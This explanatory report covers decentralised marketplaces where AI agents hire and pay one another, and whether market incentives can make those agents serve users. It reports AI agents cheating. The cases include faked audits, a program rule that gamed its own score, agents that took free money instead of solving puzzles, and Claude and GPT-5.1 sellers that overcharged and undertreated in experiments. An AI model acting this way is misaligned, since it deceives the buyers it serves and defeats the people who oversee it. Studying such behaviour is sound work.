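# Decentralised marketplaces of AI agents: what market incentives can and cannot guarantee

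## How a decentralised market for AI agents works

A decentralised marketplace of AI agents is an online market in which programs find, hire, pay and rate one another without a central company deciding who may trade. An AI agent here is a program built on an AI model that takes actions such as hiring, paying or delivering work with little human review. Several of these markets opened in 2025 and 2026, mostly on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite an entry. Some supporters hope that agents that earn money only by being useful will serve their users well. Market-driven alignment is this report's term for that hope.

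The user is the person or organisation a service is bought for. The buying agent chooses and pays for services on the user's behalf, and the provider is the AI agent that sells them. Each agent has an operator, the person or firm that runs it and keeps its earnings. A provider is only software, and an operator may run one provider or several thousand, under names with no visible connection.

A developer usually fills the buying agent's wallet with stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a value of one dollar each, and the agent spends them without asking a person to approve each purchase (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Agents buy computing power, live web data, answers from a more capable AI model and automated checks of software for security flaws.

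### Markets with and without a gatekeeper

On Amazon or a phone's app store, by contrast, a company runs the market. It can check sellers before letting them in, suspend them after complaints and refund buyers. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that such a company keeps the transaction history and can demand business credentials or a verified means of payment. A seller who cheats there risks not only a bad score but also a ban that is hard to return from.

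Anyone can join a permissionless market, because no authority checks or admits participants. Agents "register and transact freely" (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026, *AgentValve*). A market is decentralised when its rules and records sit in smart contracts rather than in a company's private database. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that can hold money and release it only under conditions fixed in advance. Markets usually have both properties, but not always. A company can run a marketplace's website and choose what the front page lists, and still have no power to stop two agents from trading through the same contracts.

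Nobody in such a market is responsible for putting things right, so a buyer who pays for poor work has no one to turn to unless the parties agreed beforehand on someone to handle complaints.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small software firm tells its buying agent to get a security audit of some code. The price is $10. An honest audit costs the provider $8 to produce, mostly in computing. A fake one, a confident report with no real examination behind it, costs $1. A real audit is worth $14 to the firm and a fake one is worth nothing. (The figures are invented, and round on purpose.)

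| | Honest audit | Fake audit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $10 |
| Provider's cost | $8 | $1 |
| Provider's profit | $2 | $9 |
| User's gain or loss | +$4 | −$10 |
| Both sides together | +$6 | −$1 |

So the trade is worth making if the audit is real, but the provider earns $7 more by faking it. The question at each step of the purchase is whether that step reduces the provider's gain from faking.

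#### Finding a provider

The buying agent first needs a list of candidates. The best-known public list follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts. The standard is meant to let agents from different organisations find and choose one another with no earlier relationship (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025, *ERC-8004*). It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains a few days later. It consists of three registries, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how each works.

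The identity registry gives every agent a number and a link to a file, stored elsewhere, in which the agent's owner describes its services and lists their web addresses. The entry also names a wallet for payments. The identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else, along with the agent's number and history. The contract checks that whoever edits an entry has the right to, and that a new payment wallet belongs to the person who adds it. No one checks whether the description is true, whether the service works or which person is behind it.

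The reputation registry stores ratings, each with the rater's address, a score and up to two short labels for what the score measures, such as uptime or success rate. An agent's owner cannot rate it from their own address. A rater can withdraw a rating, but the entry stays visible and is marked as withdrawn.

The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might run the job again with its own deposit at risk, or supply a cryptographic proof that a certain computation took place. This registry would help most with the audit, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed copy in operation on the main networks up to 13 May 2026. The other two registries gave a buyer only the provider's description of itself and whatever scores strangers had left.

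#### Paying over the web

The simplest way to pay is x402, which Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025), in *x402*, published in May 2025 at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. Web servers answer requests with numbered codes, of which 404 ("Not Found") is the famous one. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and for most of the web's history it lay dormant. The protocol puts it to use. The sequence, as Cloudflare's *x402* sets it out, is short:

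1. The buying agent requests something from the provider's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the token it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The buying agent sends the request again with a signed payment attached.
4. The server verifies the payment, directly or through a go-between known as a facilitator, and settles it on the blockchain.
5. The server returns what the agent paid for.

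Paying doesn't require opening an account or entering a card. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. According to Grigera Naón, a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, has looked after the protocol since July 2026.

The blockchain then shows an amount, a time and two addresses, but not what the money bought, because the request and the reply travel over the ordinary web. The facilitator can't help a dissatisfied buyer either, because it forwards money to the seller and never returns it (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*). This hardly matters for a data lookup that costs a tenth of a cent, but the agent buying the audit would pay $10 before seeing any of the report.

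#### Holding the money in escrow

Escrow means holding the payment until the work is accepted or rejected. In agent markets, a smart contract does this. The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a common form for this escrow.

The buying agent opens a job with a description and a deadline, and names an evaluator, the party that decides whether the delivered work earns payment. Once the two sides agree on $10, the buying agent pays it into the contract and can no longer withdraw it at will. The provider does the audit and submits it, but the ledger stores only a short reference to the report. This is typically a hash, a fingerprint computed from the report that would change if anyone altered a word. The evaluator then either completes the job, which sends the $10 to the provider (less any marketplace fee), or rejects it, which returns the $10 to the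 buying agent. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone may trigger a refund, even if the provider has delivered.

The evaluator can be the buying agent itself, an outside party or another smart contract that runs an automatic test. Marketplaces may also add their own rules, such as a minimum reputation for providers.

This process determines who can move the money and when, but it does not ensure that the audit is any good. Because a fake report can also be hashed, the hash proves only which report the provider submitted. Only the evaluator judges the report's quality, and whether evaluators judge well is a separate problem.

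#### Leaving a rating

Afterwards, the buying agent can post a score to the ERC-8004 reputation registry. The escrow standard has no ratings of its own. Crapis and colleagues recommend but do not require that marketplaces turn each finished job into a reputation signal for the provider, positive if the job was completed and negative or neutral if it was rejected. The rater can attach a proof of payment, such as the reference number of an x402 transaction. Because this proof is optional, accounts that never bought anything may also be able to post ratings.

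Suppose the provider faked the audit and the evaluator approved it. The public record would be the same as for an honest audit: a registered identity, a payment of $10, a fingerprint of some document, a completed job and perhaps a score of 95 out of 100.

### Markets now in operation

Olas, a company that builds agents for the cryptocurrency business, opened its Mech Marketplace on 27 February 2025. An agent that lacks a skill can hire another agent that has it and pay in cryptocurrency, with no human involved. SiliconANGLE's *Olas launches decentralized AI marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (2025) reported the company's claim that its platform had by then handled more than 2 million transactions between agents. The tracking site behind ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* counted 3.4 million paid requests on Olas by late October 2026, but only 100 suppliers handling them.

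NEAR AI Agent Market runs more like a job board. A user posts a task and a budget, agents bid, the user picks one, and the money goes into escrow until the agent delivers. If the two sides disagree about quality, a "dispute agent", also an AI, hears both and decides. NEAR AI (2026) promises "no corporate gatekeepers" and expects AI agents to replace contracts and courts, which is an ambitious role for the dispute agent. The market opened no later than 4 February 2026. The announcement is now dated 10 June 2026, but an earlier copy on NEAR AI's site has readers' comments from 4 February, and The Cryptonomist's *NEAR AI agents power new decentralized marketplace for autonomous economic transactions* (2026) appeared the next day. The market opened as an alpha, or early test version, according to *The Unified Commerce Layer* by NEAR's co-founder, who writes as ilblackdragon.

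On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace called OKX AI to developers, after a private trial with fifty early service firms. In *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, Ramesh (2026) writes that people can use it without an OKX account, but that the company plans to run security and anti-fraud checks on the system. By doing so, OKX would take back part of the gatekeeper's job, which its customers may welcome.

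Agentverse, from the company Fetch.ai, combines a public registry, hosting for agents and a payment system that accepts both cards and tokens. It had more than 36,000 registered agents by March 2026. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, compare it with the agent platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which offer far richer services but keep identity and discovery inside their own systems and restrict who can join.

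Even x402 has large players. Coinbase operates the main catalogue in which sellers list their services. Anyone can set up a facilitator, but Ling and colleagues found that a single one relayed 63.5% of all x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated.

### How much trade there is

The agent economy already looks big when measured by the number of payments. Zhang and colleagues put x402 at over 160 million payments in the year to June 2026. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, found 198.9 million across three blockchains by early September. Grigera Naón reported figures from Chainalysis, another tracing firm, showing that the running total on Base alone passed 138 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly 1,500 a little over a year earlier. These counts are not fully consistent because each analyst covers different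 blockchains and defines an x402 payment differently.

The payments are small. Hodge's 198.9 million payments total roughly $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each, and Chainalysis found that more than 87% of payments on Base were for less than ten cents. A card company's processing fee can exceed the price of a service that small, which is a large part of the reason for paying this way. The $10 audit is a large purchase by comparison.

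According to Hodge, most of this volume does not come from agents, and much of it is not commerce. Ling and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure how much is real trade. They took 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, made between September 2025 and June 2026 and worth $44.1 million in total, and traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the money went next. A payment was not a real purchase if the money returned to its original source.

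| What the trail shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money circles in a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one linked group of wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Neither shown: the money reaches someone outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets that mostly paid themselves account for about 27 million payments, and all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. In another case, a funder put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. The recipient sent 98% of what it received straight back to the funder. Such traffic costs the people generating it almost nothing because the facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that about $355,583 in fees would be enough to reproduce the entire payment count.

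The middle row calls for some caution because a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents will naturally fund them all from one account, and its internal payments may have real customers behind them. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range. At the high end, at most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million is not provably fictitious. At the low end, $187,861 demonstrably went from outside payers to an identifiable service. Over the 280 days of the study, that is roughly $670 to $72,000 a day for all of Base.

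Other estimates fall towards the top of this range, though they cover different periods and blockchains. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives about $15 million of x402 volume after adjustment. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives $19 million and covers a joint analysis by Visa and the data firm Artemis, which attributes about 90% of the spending to some 4,000 wallets. Adjustments can only remove payments that look artificial, so they may also remove genuine ones, such as those from an honest agent that pays a tenth of a cent every minute.

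Chainalysis is more optimistic. It found that the median new wallet now makes its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025, and that around 90% of the active wallets it tracked received more money within a month. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work. That may be right, but a script that funds many wallets and makes payments from them would produce the same figures.

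The number of registered identities is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 by October 2026, while ASPERN's tracker showed 1.68 million ERC-8004 registrations by late that month, possibly because it covers more blockchains. Only a small minority of registrations lead to a working service. Coinbase's catalogue gives a better idea of how many sellers do any business. In June 2026 it held 25,163 listings for Base, which Ling and colleagues traced to 811 payment addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned a total of at least $10, the price of one audit.

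## The argument that payment makes agents serve users

Market-driven alignment is the claim that paying agents for useful services, combined with reputation and competition, is enough to make them serve users well. This is controversial because it implies that nobody has to inspect an agent's goals, vet its operator or supervise its work. Few people would deny the weaker claim that payment influences what operators build.

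In its strongest form, the argument starts from the premise that a provider earns money only when a buyer chooses to hire it. Buyers return to providers that served them well and warn others about the rest, and they always have alternatives because anyone can enter the market. A provider that serves users badly therefore loses income until its operator improves it or shuts it down. Eventually the providers still in business are the ones that serve users well, whatever their goals are.

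Developers train AI models instead of writing their rules by hand, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that no one can be sure what the resulting agents are optimising. Payment is appealing largely because a method that worked on conduct alone could avoid this problem.

### Three ways payment could work

A payment does not change the software that receives it, so the argument needs some route from the money to the behaviour.

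The most obvious route is for an operator to tell its agent to earn as much as it can. The agent then does honest audits because it expects them to pay better in the long run. *Alignment as equilibrium design* starts from the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the size of the punishment. In the example of the $10 security audit, faking the work earns the provider an extra $7. If buyers catch one fake in ten, the punishment has to cost the provider more than $70 for honesty to pay better. Payment shapes the agent's conduct, but its goal is still income, so it will fake audits whenever it expects faking them to earn more.

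Operators can also copy profitable agents and drop the rest. Suppose an operator runs twenty versions of an audit agent, keeps the three that earn most and makes new variants of them. This works even if the agents have no information about money. It changes the mix of agents on the market, and so the behaviour a buyer typically encounters. It changes the agents' goals only if the profitable versions happen to have different goals from the rest. If an agent that audits carefully and one that fakes audits convincingly earn the same, the operator will copy both.

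Finally, a developer can train a model on its earnings, using income as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. This can change the model's goals as well as its conduct, but the developer can't choose which goal it learns. A model whose goal is to find flaws earns the same as one whose goal is to write reports that buyers accept, as long as buyers accept only good reports. Training can also affect behaviour beyond the task. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to put security holes in code, and it then advised a user with marital trouble to hire an assassin.

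So every provider in a market could behave well even if none of them had good goals. This becomes a problem only when an agent finds a situation where the incentives don't reward good behaviour.

### The agoric papers

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running large computer systems as markets. They called such systems "agoric", from the Greek *agora*, or marketplace. Programs would own memory and processor time, charge one another for services and pass the cost on to the human user. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they argued that prices would carry information about everyone's priorities, so no central program would need to track them. They expected "the shaping force of consumer choice" to make these systems serve human purposes, possibly better than anything programmers could plan.

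Their companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), explains why a market should shape programs faster than it shapes human businesses. When a firm does well, the money goes to its owners, and its successful methods spread only through imperfect imitation. A successful program could keep its own earnings, rent more computing power and copy itself with small changes. Selection would then favour profitable behaviour whether or not any program aimed to make a profit.

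Miller and Drexler also used EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, to show what goes wrong without real customers. It consisted of rules that scored one another for "interestingness", and high scores won computing time. One rule reached the top score just by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated highly. Miller and Drexler's remedy was money that programs can't create. A ring of programs that only pay one another will run out of money buying computing time, unless someone outside the ring pays for what it produces, and that money ultimately comes from a person. This works only if the ring pays its own costs, unlike the wallets behind the circular x402 payments on Base.

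The two listed fraud, monopoly, business cycles and public goods as problems that would remain in a market. They summed up the profit motive as an instruction to do what people will pay for, "but cheat customers, if your reputation won't catch up with you". They were more optimistic about harm to outsiders, reasoning that programs would sell only information and have no air or water to pollute. That was a reasonable view in 1988, but programs now send emails, move money and log in to other people's computers.

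### The Hayek machine

In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a small market of this kind, called the Hayek machine, and introduced it in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), he described the result as giving each agent "the motivation of improving performance of the whole system". *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) sets out the rules in detail.

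Their main test was a puzzle called Blocks World. The machine has to copy a stack of coloured blocks, using blocks from three other stacks and moving one at a time. It gets a reward only if the finished copy is right.

The agents are small programs, at first just random code, and each has some money. They take turns at moving the blocks and buy each turn at auction:

1. Each agent simulates its own moves from the current position and estimates what the result would be worth.
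2. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that had the previous turn, then makes its moves.
4. It collects any reward from the puzzle, plus the next winner's bid.

Suppose agent A buys a turn for $3. B then pays A $5, C pays B $8, and C finishes the stack and collects the $10 reward. A makes $2, B $3 and C $2. A and B don't receive the reward, but they earn money by leaving the blocks in a position that is worth more to the next agent. An agent that leaves the stack in a worse position won't find anyone willing to pay much for it.

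An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy the standard amount and takes a share of its profits, usually a tenth. Every agent also pays a small tax on the computing it uses. The system deletes any agent whose money falls below its starting capital.

With these rules, the machine learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed 8 at most. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

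Baum and Durdanovic then deliberately broke the rules. When agents could get money from nowhere, they learned to do that and left the puzzles unsolved. When money drained out of the system too quickly, the population collapsed into essentially random agents. In another version, Baum and Durdanovic picked each winner by lottery, and a higher bid only improved the odds. An agent could then lose control of the blocks to a lower bidder, and the system never solved puzzles with more than six blocks.

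The payment rules clearly mattered, but the machine also had an advantage that a market for services lacks. All its money came from completed puzzles, and a stack either matches or it doesn't, so no agent could get paid for merely looking useful.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived the design with language models. All its agents run on one model that the researchers never retrain, so they differ only in their written instructions, fixed bids and money. Wealthy agents write variations on their own instructions, and new agents replace bankrupt ones. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the market averaged 43.9% accuracy across runs, below the 51.9% that the same model scored working alone without the agents' tight length limits. In the best run, the market's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0%.

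Qi and colleagues also switched off all payments before testing. They used the market to assemble a good team, but did not test how the agents behaved while still competing for income.

### From agoric systems to blockchains

One obstacle in 1988, according to *Markets and Computation*, was that no one had found a secure way for computers that distrust each other to share an official currency without relying on a trusted bank. Blockchains later provided one. Marginal Revolution's *Hayek in the Machine* (2019) described blockchains as a way to govern economies of machines as well as of people. Miller became chief scientist of Agoric, a blockchain company.

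SingularityNET and Fetch.ai, both founded in 2017, were among the first to try to build open markets where AI services trade for tokens. Fetch.ai's Agentverse still follows that plan. Dey and Viradecha want its agents to borrow computing power against future income and to pool the risk of failures. They also want smart contracts to enforce service agreements automatically, which would take the marketplace "from trust-based to trust-verified". This should work for a promise that a server will answer within two seconds, but hardly for a promise of a thorough audit.

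### Advocates and doubters today

*The future of AI alignment is economic not just technical*, a blog post from the blockchain company Chainscore Labs, makes the boldest version of the claim. It predicts that programmable incentives, not better training, will solve alignment. The aim is a system where "ethical behavior is the most profitable strategy for staked operators", meaning operators who have put down a deposit they can lose. As evidence, the post cites the $16 billion or more that investors have locked into related blockchain schemes, which shows demand for such schemes but is not evidence of how agents behave.

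*From Social Brains to Agent Societies* argues more carefully that "we should treat AI alignment as an incentive design problem". Employers rarely expect a contractor to share all their values, and rely instead on bonuses, commissions and legal penalties. This is a good description of how people manage one another, but a permissionless market doesn't supply the legal penalties.

*Marketic agents project intro* proposes a market of AIs with humans as the consumers, and concedes that sellers can trick consumers. It argues that if any method of oversight works at all, consumers will buy their information from whoever offers that method. That may be true, but a firm that can't judge an audit may be no better at judging the people who check audits.

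Other researchers want someone to be in charge of the incentives. In *Agentic Enterprise*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) propose a market for agents that serve companies. A planner would run the market, set the rewards and answer to users for safety. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) think markets could steer agents towards social goals if people design those markets for that purpose. Otherwise, they expect an agent economy to emerge by accident, with crashes that could spread to the ordinary economy.

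Hadfield and Koh have a more basic doubt, which they trace to a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield on incomplete contracts. No contract covers every situation. The software firm might ask for a report on all the security flaws in its code and forget to forbid the provider from selling the list. Shared norms and courts fill such gaps between people, and a human auditor would hardly need to be told not to sell it. An agent built to earn whatever the contract pays for has no particular reason to fill the gaps the same way.

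A user's instructions to a buying agent have gaps too, so the agent will sometimes buy things the user wouldn't have chosen. If many buying agents make the same mistakes, prices will also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh show that prices avoid this distortion if each buyer is too small to move them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Thousands of buying agents running on the same few models probably wouldn't meet these conditions. Hadfield and Koh also argue that markets need property, contract and agency law to function well, and that people built these institutions for people.

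### The six premises

Market-driven alignment rests on six premises:

1. Buyers can tell good service from bad.
2. Bad service costs the provider more than it gains.
3. Buying agents choose what is best for their users.
4. Providers compete and do not collude.
5. All important effects fall on the trading parties.
6. What users will pay for matches what is good for them.

The argument needs all six premises. The table shows what happens to the $10 audit, which costs $8 to do honestly and is worth $14 to the firm, when one premise fails and the other five hold. The last column gives the nearest condition in the first welfare theorem, the main result in economics about when markets work well.

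| Premise that fails | What can happen | Condition in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buyers can judge quality | The firm pays for a fake audit and never finds out | Buyers know what they are buying |
| 2. Bad service doesn't pay | The firm finds out, but the provider keeps its $9 profit and returns under a new name | Sellers deliver what they sold |
| 3. Buying agents choose well | The buying agent hires whoever is listed first and gets a weaker audit for the same $10 | Buyers choose the best they can afford |
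| 4. Providers compete | Every provider charges $13.90, so the firm gains 10 cents instead of $4 | No one can influence prices |
| 5. No effects on outsiders | The firm orders an audit of a rival's software and uses the flaws to break in | Trades affect only the people making them |
| 6. Payment tracks what is good | A shopkeeper whose livelihood depends on her website has only $6 to spend, and gets no audit | None |

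A firm that pays an agent to break into a rival's system may be well served by the purchase. But every user is a third party to everyone else's trades, so many such purchases could leave all users worse off.

### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put the theorem into its modern form in the early 1950s. It concerns a market in equilibrium, where supply equals demand at the going prices. If the conditions in the table hold, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

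The proof starts by supposing that some rearrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their income, or they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But total income equals the value of everything people own plus all profits, and firms are already making as much profit as they can at these prices. The economy therefore can't produce goods worth more than total income, so the rearrangement is impossible.

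The argument depends mostly on the step "she would have bought it already". That step fails if Ann couldn't tell the other bundle was better, or if her buying agent overlooked it.

The theorem guarantees its result whenever its stated conditions hold, so anyone relying on it has to check that the market in question meets them. The Hayek machine's success with stacks of blocks and the observation that most shops don't cheat their customers are evidence only of a tendency, meaning something that usually happens.

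*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) also gives a guarantee about AI agents, for the case where developers try to match a user's interests but miss by random amounts. With enough such agents, the average of their goals falls within any chosen distance of the user's, with any chosen probability short of certainty, even if no single agent is well aligned. However, the proof requires the errors to be independent and to centre on what the user wants. If all the models share a bias, such as a tendency to flatter the buyer, adding more of them won't remove it.

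The first welfare theorem takes wants and budgets as given, so it has no counterpart to the sixth premise. An economy where one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto-efficient. To conclude that an efficient market serves users well, we must therefore also assume that what users will pay for matches what is good for them.

### When paying for something isn't a sign that it helps

How much people will pay depends on how much they have. The shopkeeper may need her audit more than the software firm needs its own, but she will pay only $6 and the firm will pay $14. Competition helps her by pushing the price down from $10 towards $8, but it won't push the price below what the work costs, so she still goes without the audit. This outcome is also efficient, because providing the audit for $6 would leave someone else at least $2 out of pocket.

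Poorer users may also have worse agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They add that agents could negotiate far more often than people do, so small disadvantages could accumulate.

Economists usually reply that it is better to give people money and leave the market alone. This reply rests on the second welfare theorem, which shows that, under somewhat stricter conditions than the first, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. But redistribution requires someone with the power to tax, and a permissionless market has no one with that power.

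People also pay for services they later regret. Suppose an agent writes an endless personalised serial at ten cents an episode. The episodes are as good as promised, rivals keep the price low and nobody else is affected. One reader gets through ten a night, sleeps badly, and at the end of the month wishes he had kept his $30 and slept instead. The first five premises all hold, and his payments look the same on the blockchain as those of a delighted customer. Competition even makes the problem worse, because providers win customers by making their episodes harder to put down.

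A defender of markets can ask who would judge what is good for a user better than the user does. *Comparative Ecology* compares the profit motive with the motives of politicians who want votes and officials who want bigger budgets, and finds that each goes wrong in its own way. That is a fair objection to letting a committee decide what adults read, but it doesn't make the premise true.

A buying agent could help if the reader told it in advance to stop at two episodes. But if he then tells it at midnight to carry on, it has to disobey one of the two instructions. Hadfield and Koh treat the question of when an agent should defer to its user as a design choice. Market pressure will also affect that choice, because an operator whose agents refuse midnight requests may lose customers to one whose agents comply.

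*Market Intermediaries* also argues that personal agents are unlikely to fix this. A company the size of Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts when each is worth only $20, so users will keep getting standard terms. The paper proposes an AI intermediary that bargains for many users at once and pays companies for outcomes those users value. This would tie payment more closely to what is good for people, but someone would have to measure whether their lives had improved, which is harder than judging an audit.

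Regret hardly matters for most of what agents buy today, such as computing power and data. The premise is close to true for routine business purchases by firms that can afford them. It is much weaker when agents sell directly to people, especially if those people are poor or the service is hard to stop buying.

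## Services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

The first of the six premises is that buyers can tell good service from bad. Whether this holds depends on what they are buying. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the part the garage replaced was broken.

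Agents sell search goods, experience goods and credence goods. A stock photograph is a search good if the buying agent can look at a preview. A live feed of web data is an experience good, because after a day the agent knows how often the feed failed and can compare some entries with the original sites. The $10 security audit is a credence good. If the report lists no flaws, the buyer can't tell whether the code is sound or the auditor never checked it. Even a break-in six months later doesn't prove that the auditor skipped the work, since careful auditors miss flaws too.

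Buyers often cannot judge the quality of expert work. A research agent may report that no earlier study exists, and the user would have to repeat the search to be sure. A contract clause matters only if there is a dispute, and most contracts never reach a court. A patient who follows medical advice and recovers might have recovered anyway. Some buyers can judge work that others cannot. A firm with its own security engineer could judge a security audit, though it would have less need to buy one.

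### The market for lemons

George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers cannot judge quality, bad products can drive good ones out of the market. His example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to the audit, which costs $8 to do honestly or $1 to fake, and is worth $14 only if it is real.

Suppose buyers can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones but know that 75% are honest. If an honest audit is worth $14 and a dishonest one is worth nothing, an audit is worth $10.50 on average, so no sensible buyer pays more than that.

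| Share of honest providers | Most a buyer will pay | Honest provider's profit at that price | Faker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $12.60 | $4.60 | $11.60 |
| 75% | $10.50 | $2.50 | $9.50 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $0.40 | $7.40 |
| 50% | $7.00 | −$1.00 | $6.00 |

At the listed price of $10, the firm should buy only if at least 71% of providers are honest (10 divided by 14). If fewer are honest, the price has to fall. Once the honest share drops below about 57% (8 divided by 14), buyers won't pay the $8 that an honest audit costs to provide, and honest providers leave.

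The market can collapse without any outside shock. Suppose 60 honest providers and 40 fakers sell audits. The fakers earn $7 more per sale, which attracts others, and nobody in a permissionless market can keep them out. Once 20 more have joined, only half the providers are honest, so buyers offer at most $7 and the 60 honest providers quit. Buyers then know that every audit is fake and stop buying, although each real audit would have left the buyer and provider together $6 better off. An honest provider can't escape this by charging more, because a faker can post the same price.

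Buyers in Akerlof's model know the odds of getting a bad product. But if half the providers are fakers and buyers haven't noticed, trading continues, and firms pay $10 for audits worth $7 on average.

### Three ways to cheat

Sellers of repairs, medical care and audits often know more than the buyer about both what the buyer needs and what the buyer receives. Suppose some code needs a full audit, some needs only a quick automated scan, and only the provider can tell which. The provider can sell a scan where the code needs an audit (too little service) or an audit where a scan would do (too much). It can also run a scan and bill for an audit (overcharging). The fake $10 audit combines too little service with overcharging.

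In 2006 Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer worked out which rules remove sellers' incentive to cheat. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a version of their model. Half the buyers have a big problem and half a small one, but no buyer knows which they have. A cure is worth $10 to the buyer. The expensive treatment costs the seller $6 and cures either problem, while the cheap one costs $2 and cures only the small problem. Four sellers post whole-dollar prices for both treatments and compete for four buyers, who can each stay out of the market and keep $1.60.

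With no rules, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Buyers foresee this, so they expect a cure only half the time, worth $5 on average, and refuse to pay more than $3. Sellers still earn $1 at that price, so trade continues, but nobody with a big problem gets a cure.

When sellers are liable, they have to cure the problem. They still charge everyone for the expensive treatment, but competition pushes that price down to $5, a dollar above the average cost.

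Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment she received and pays only for that one. The seller prefers the treatment with the larger markup, and the buyer can infer which one that is from the price list. At prices of $3 and $7, both treatments earn the seller $1, so he gains nothing by giving the wrong one. The buyer is $5 better off on average with these prices. She would be only $3 better off with a seller whose prices favour the expensive treatment and $2 with one whose prices favour the cheap one, so sellers with unequal markups lose their customers.

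| Rule | Predicted prices | Average gain per buyer | Average gain per seller | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 for everything | $2 | $1 | $12 |
| Liability | $5 for everything | $5 | $1 | $24 |
| Verifiability | $3 cheap, $7 expensive | $5 | $1 | $24 |

So either rule is enough, provided that buyers are alike and stay with the seller who diagnosed them. Verifiability also requires that buyers pay attention to markups and that sellers choose honesty when cheating would earn them just as much.

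A permissionless market provides neither liability nor verifiability by default. Liability requires someone who can establish that an audit failed and make the operator pay. Verifiability requires evidence of what the provider did, which the hash of a report doesn't give.

### Experiments with AI sellers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran this game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, simulating 40 single-round markets for each combination of rule and instructions. Every buyer approached a seller when there was liability, but none did without it, and verifiability made no difference to that. Those buyers had good reason to stay away, because sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff cheated when they could, and sellers with no stated goal often did too.

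Erlei recruited about 300 people for each role, and they did better. Even with no rules, roughly 65% of human buyers bought, only 15 to 20% of sellers overcharged, and the markets reached 61% of the highest possible income. When Claude replaced the human sellers, with instructions to earn as much as possible, between 44% and 50% of human buyers took part and income fell to about 37% of the maximum. Yet when Claude had seen no earlier market data, each group of four sellers earned an average of 5.19, compared with 3.2 for human sellers. The buyers' total fell from 7.4 to 3.58. An operator could therefore gain from using an AI seller even though it made the market as a whole poorer.

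One round gives buyers no chance to learn, so Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, with GPT-5.1 in every role and 15 markets per condition. Sellers soon cut their prices, and when sellers were selfish, almost all buyers were buying from the fourth round on, but the cheating continued. When there were no rules and buyers could not recognise sellers, GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal chose the cheap treatment for 99.8% of big problems, compared with 73% for human sellers in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter. Verifiability lowered the human figure to 53%, but GPT-5.1's was 100%. The AI buyers looked for low prices and ignored the markups, so the mechanism that should have rewarded honest sellers did not work.

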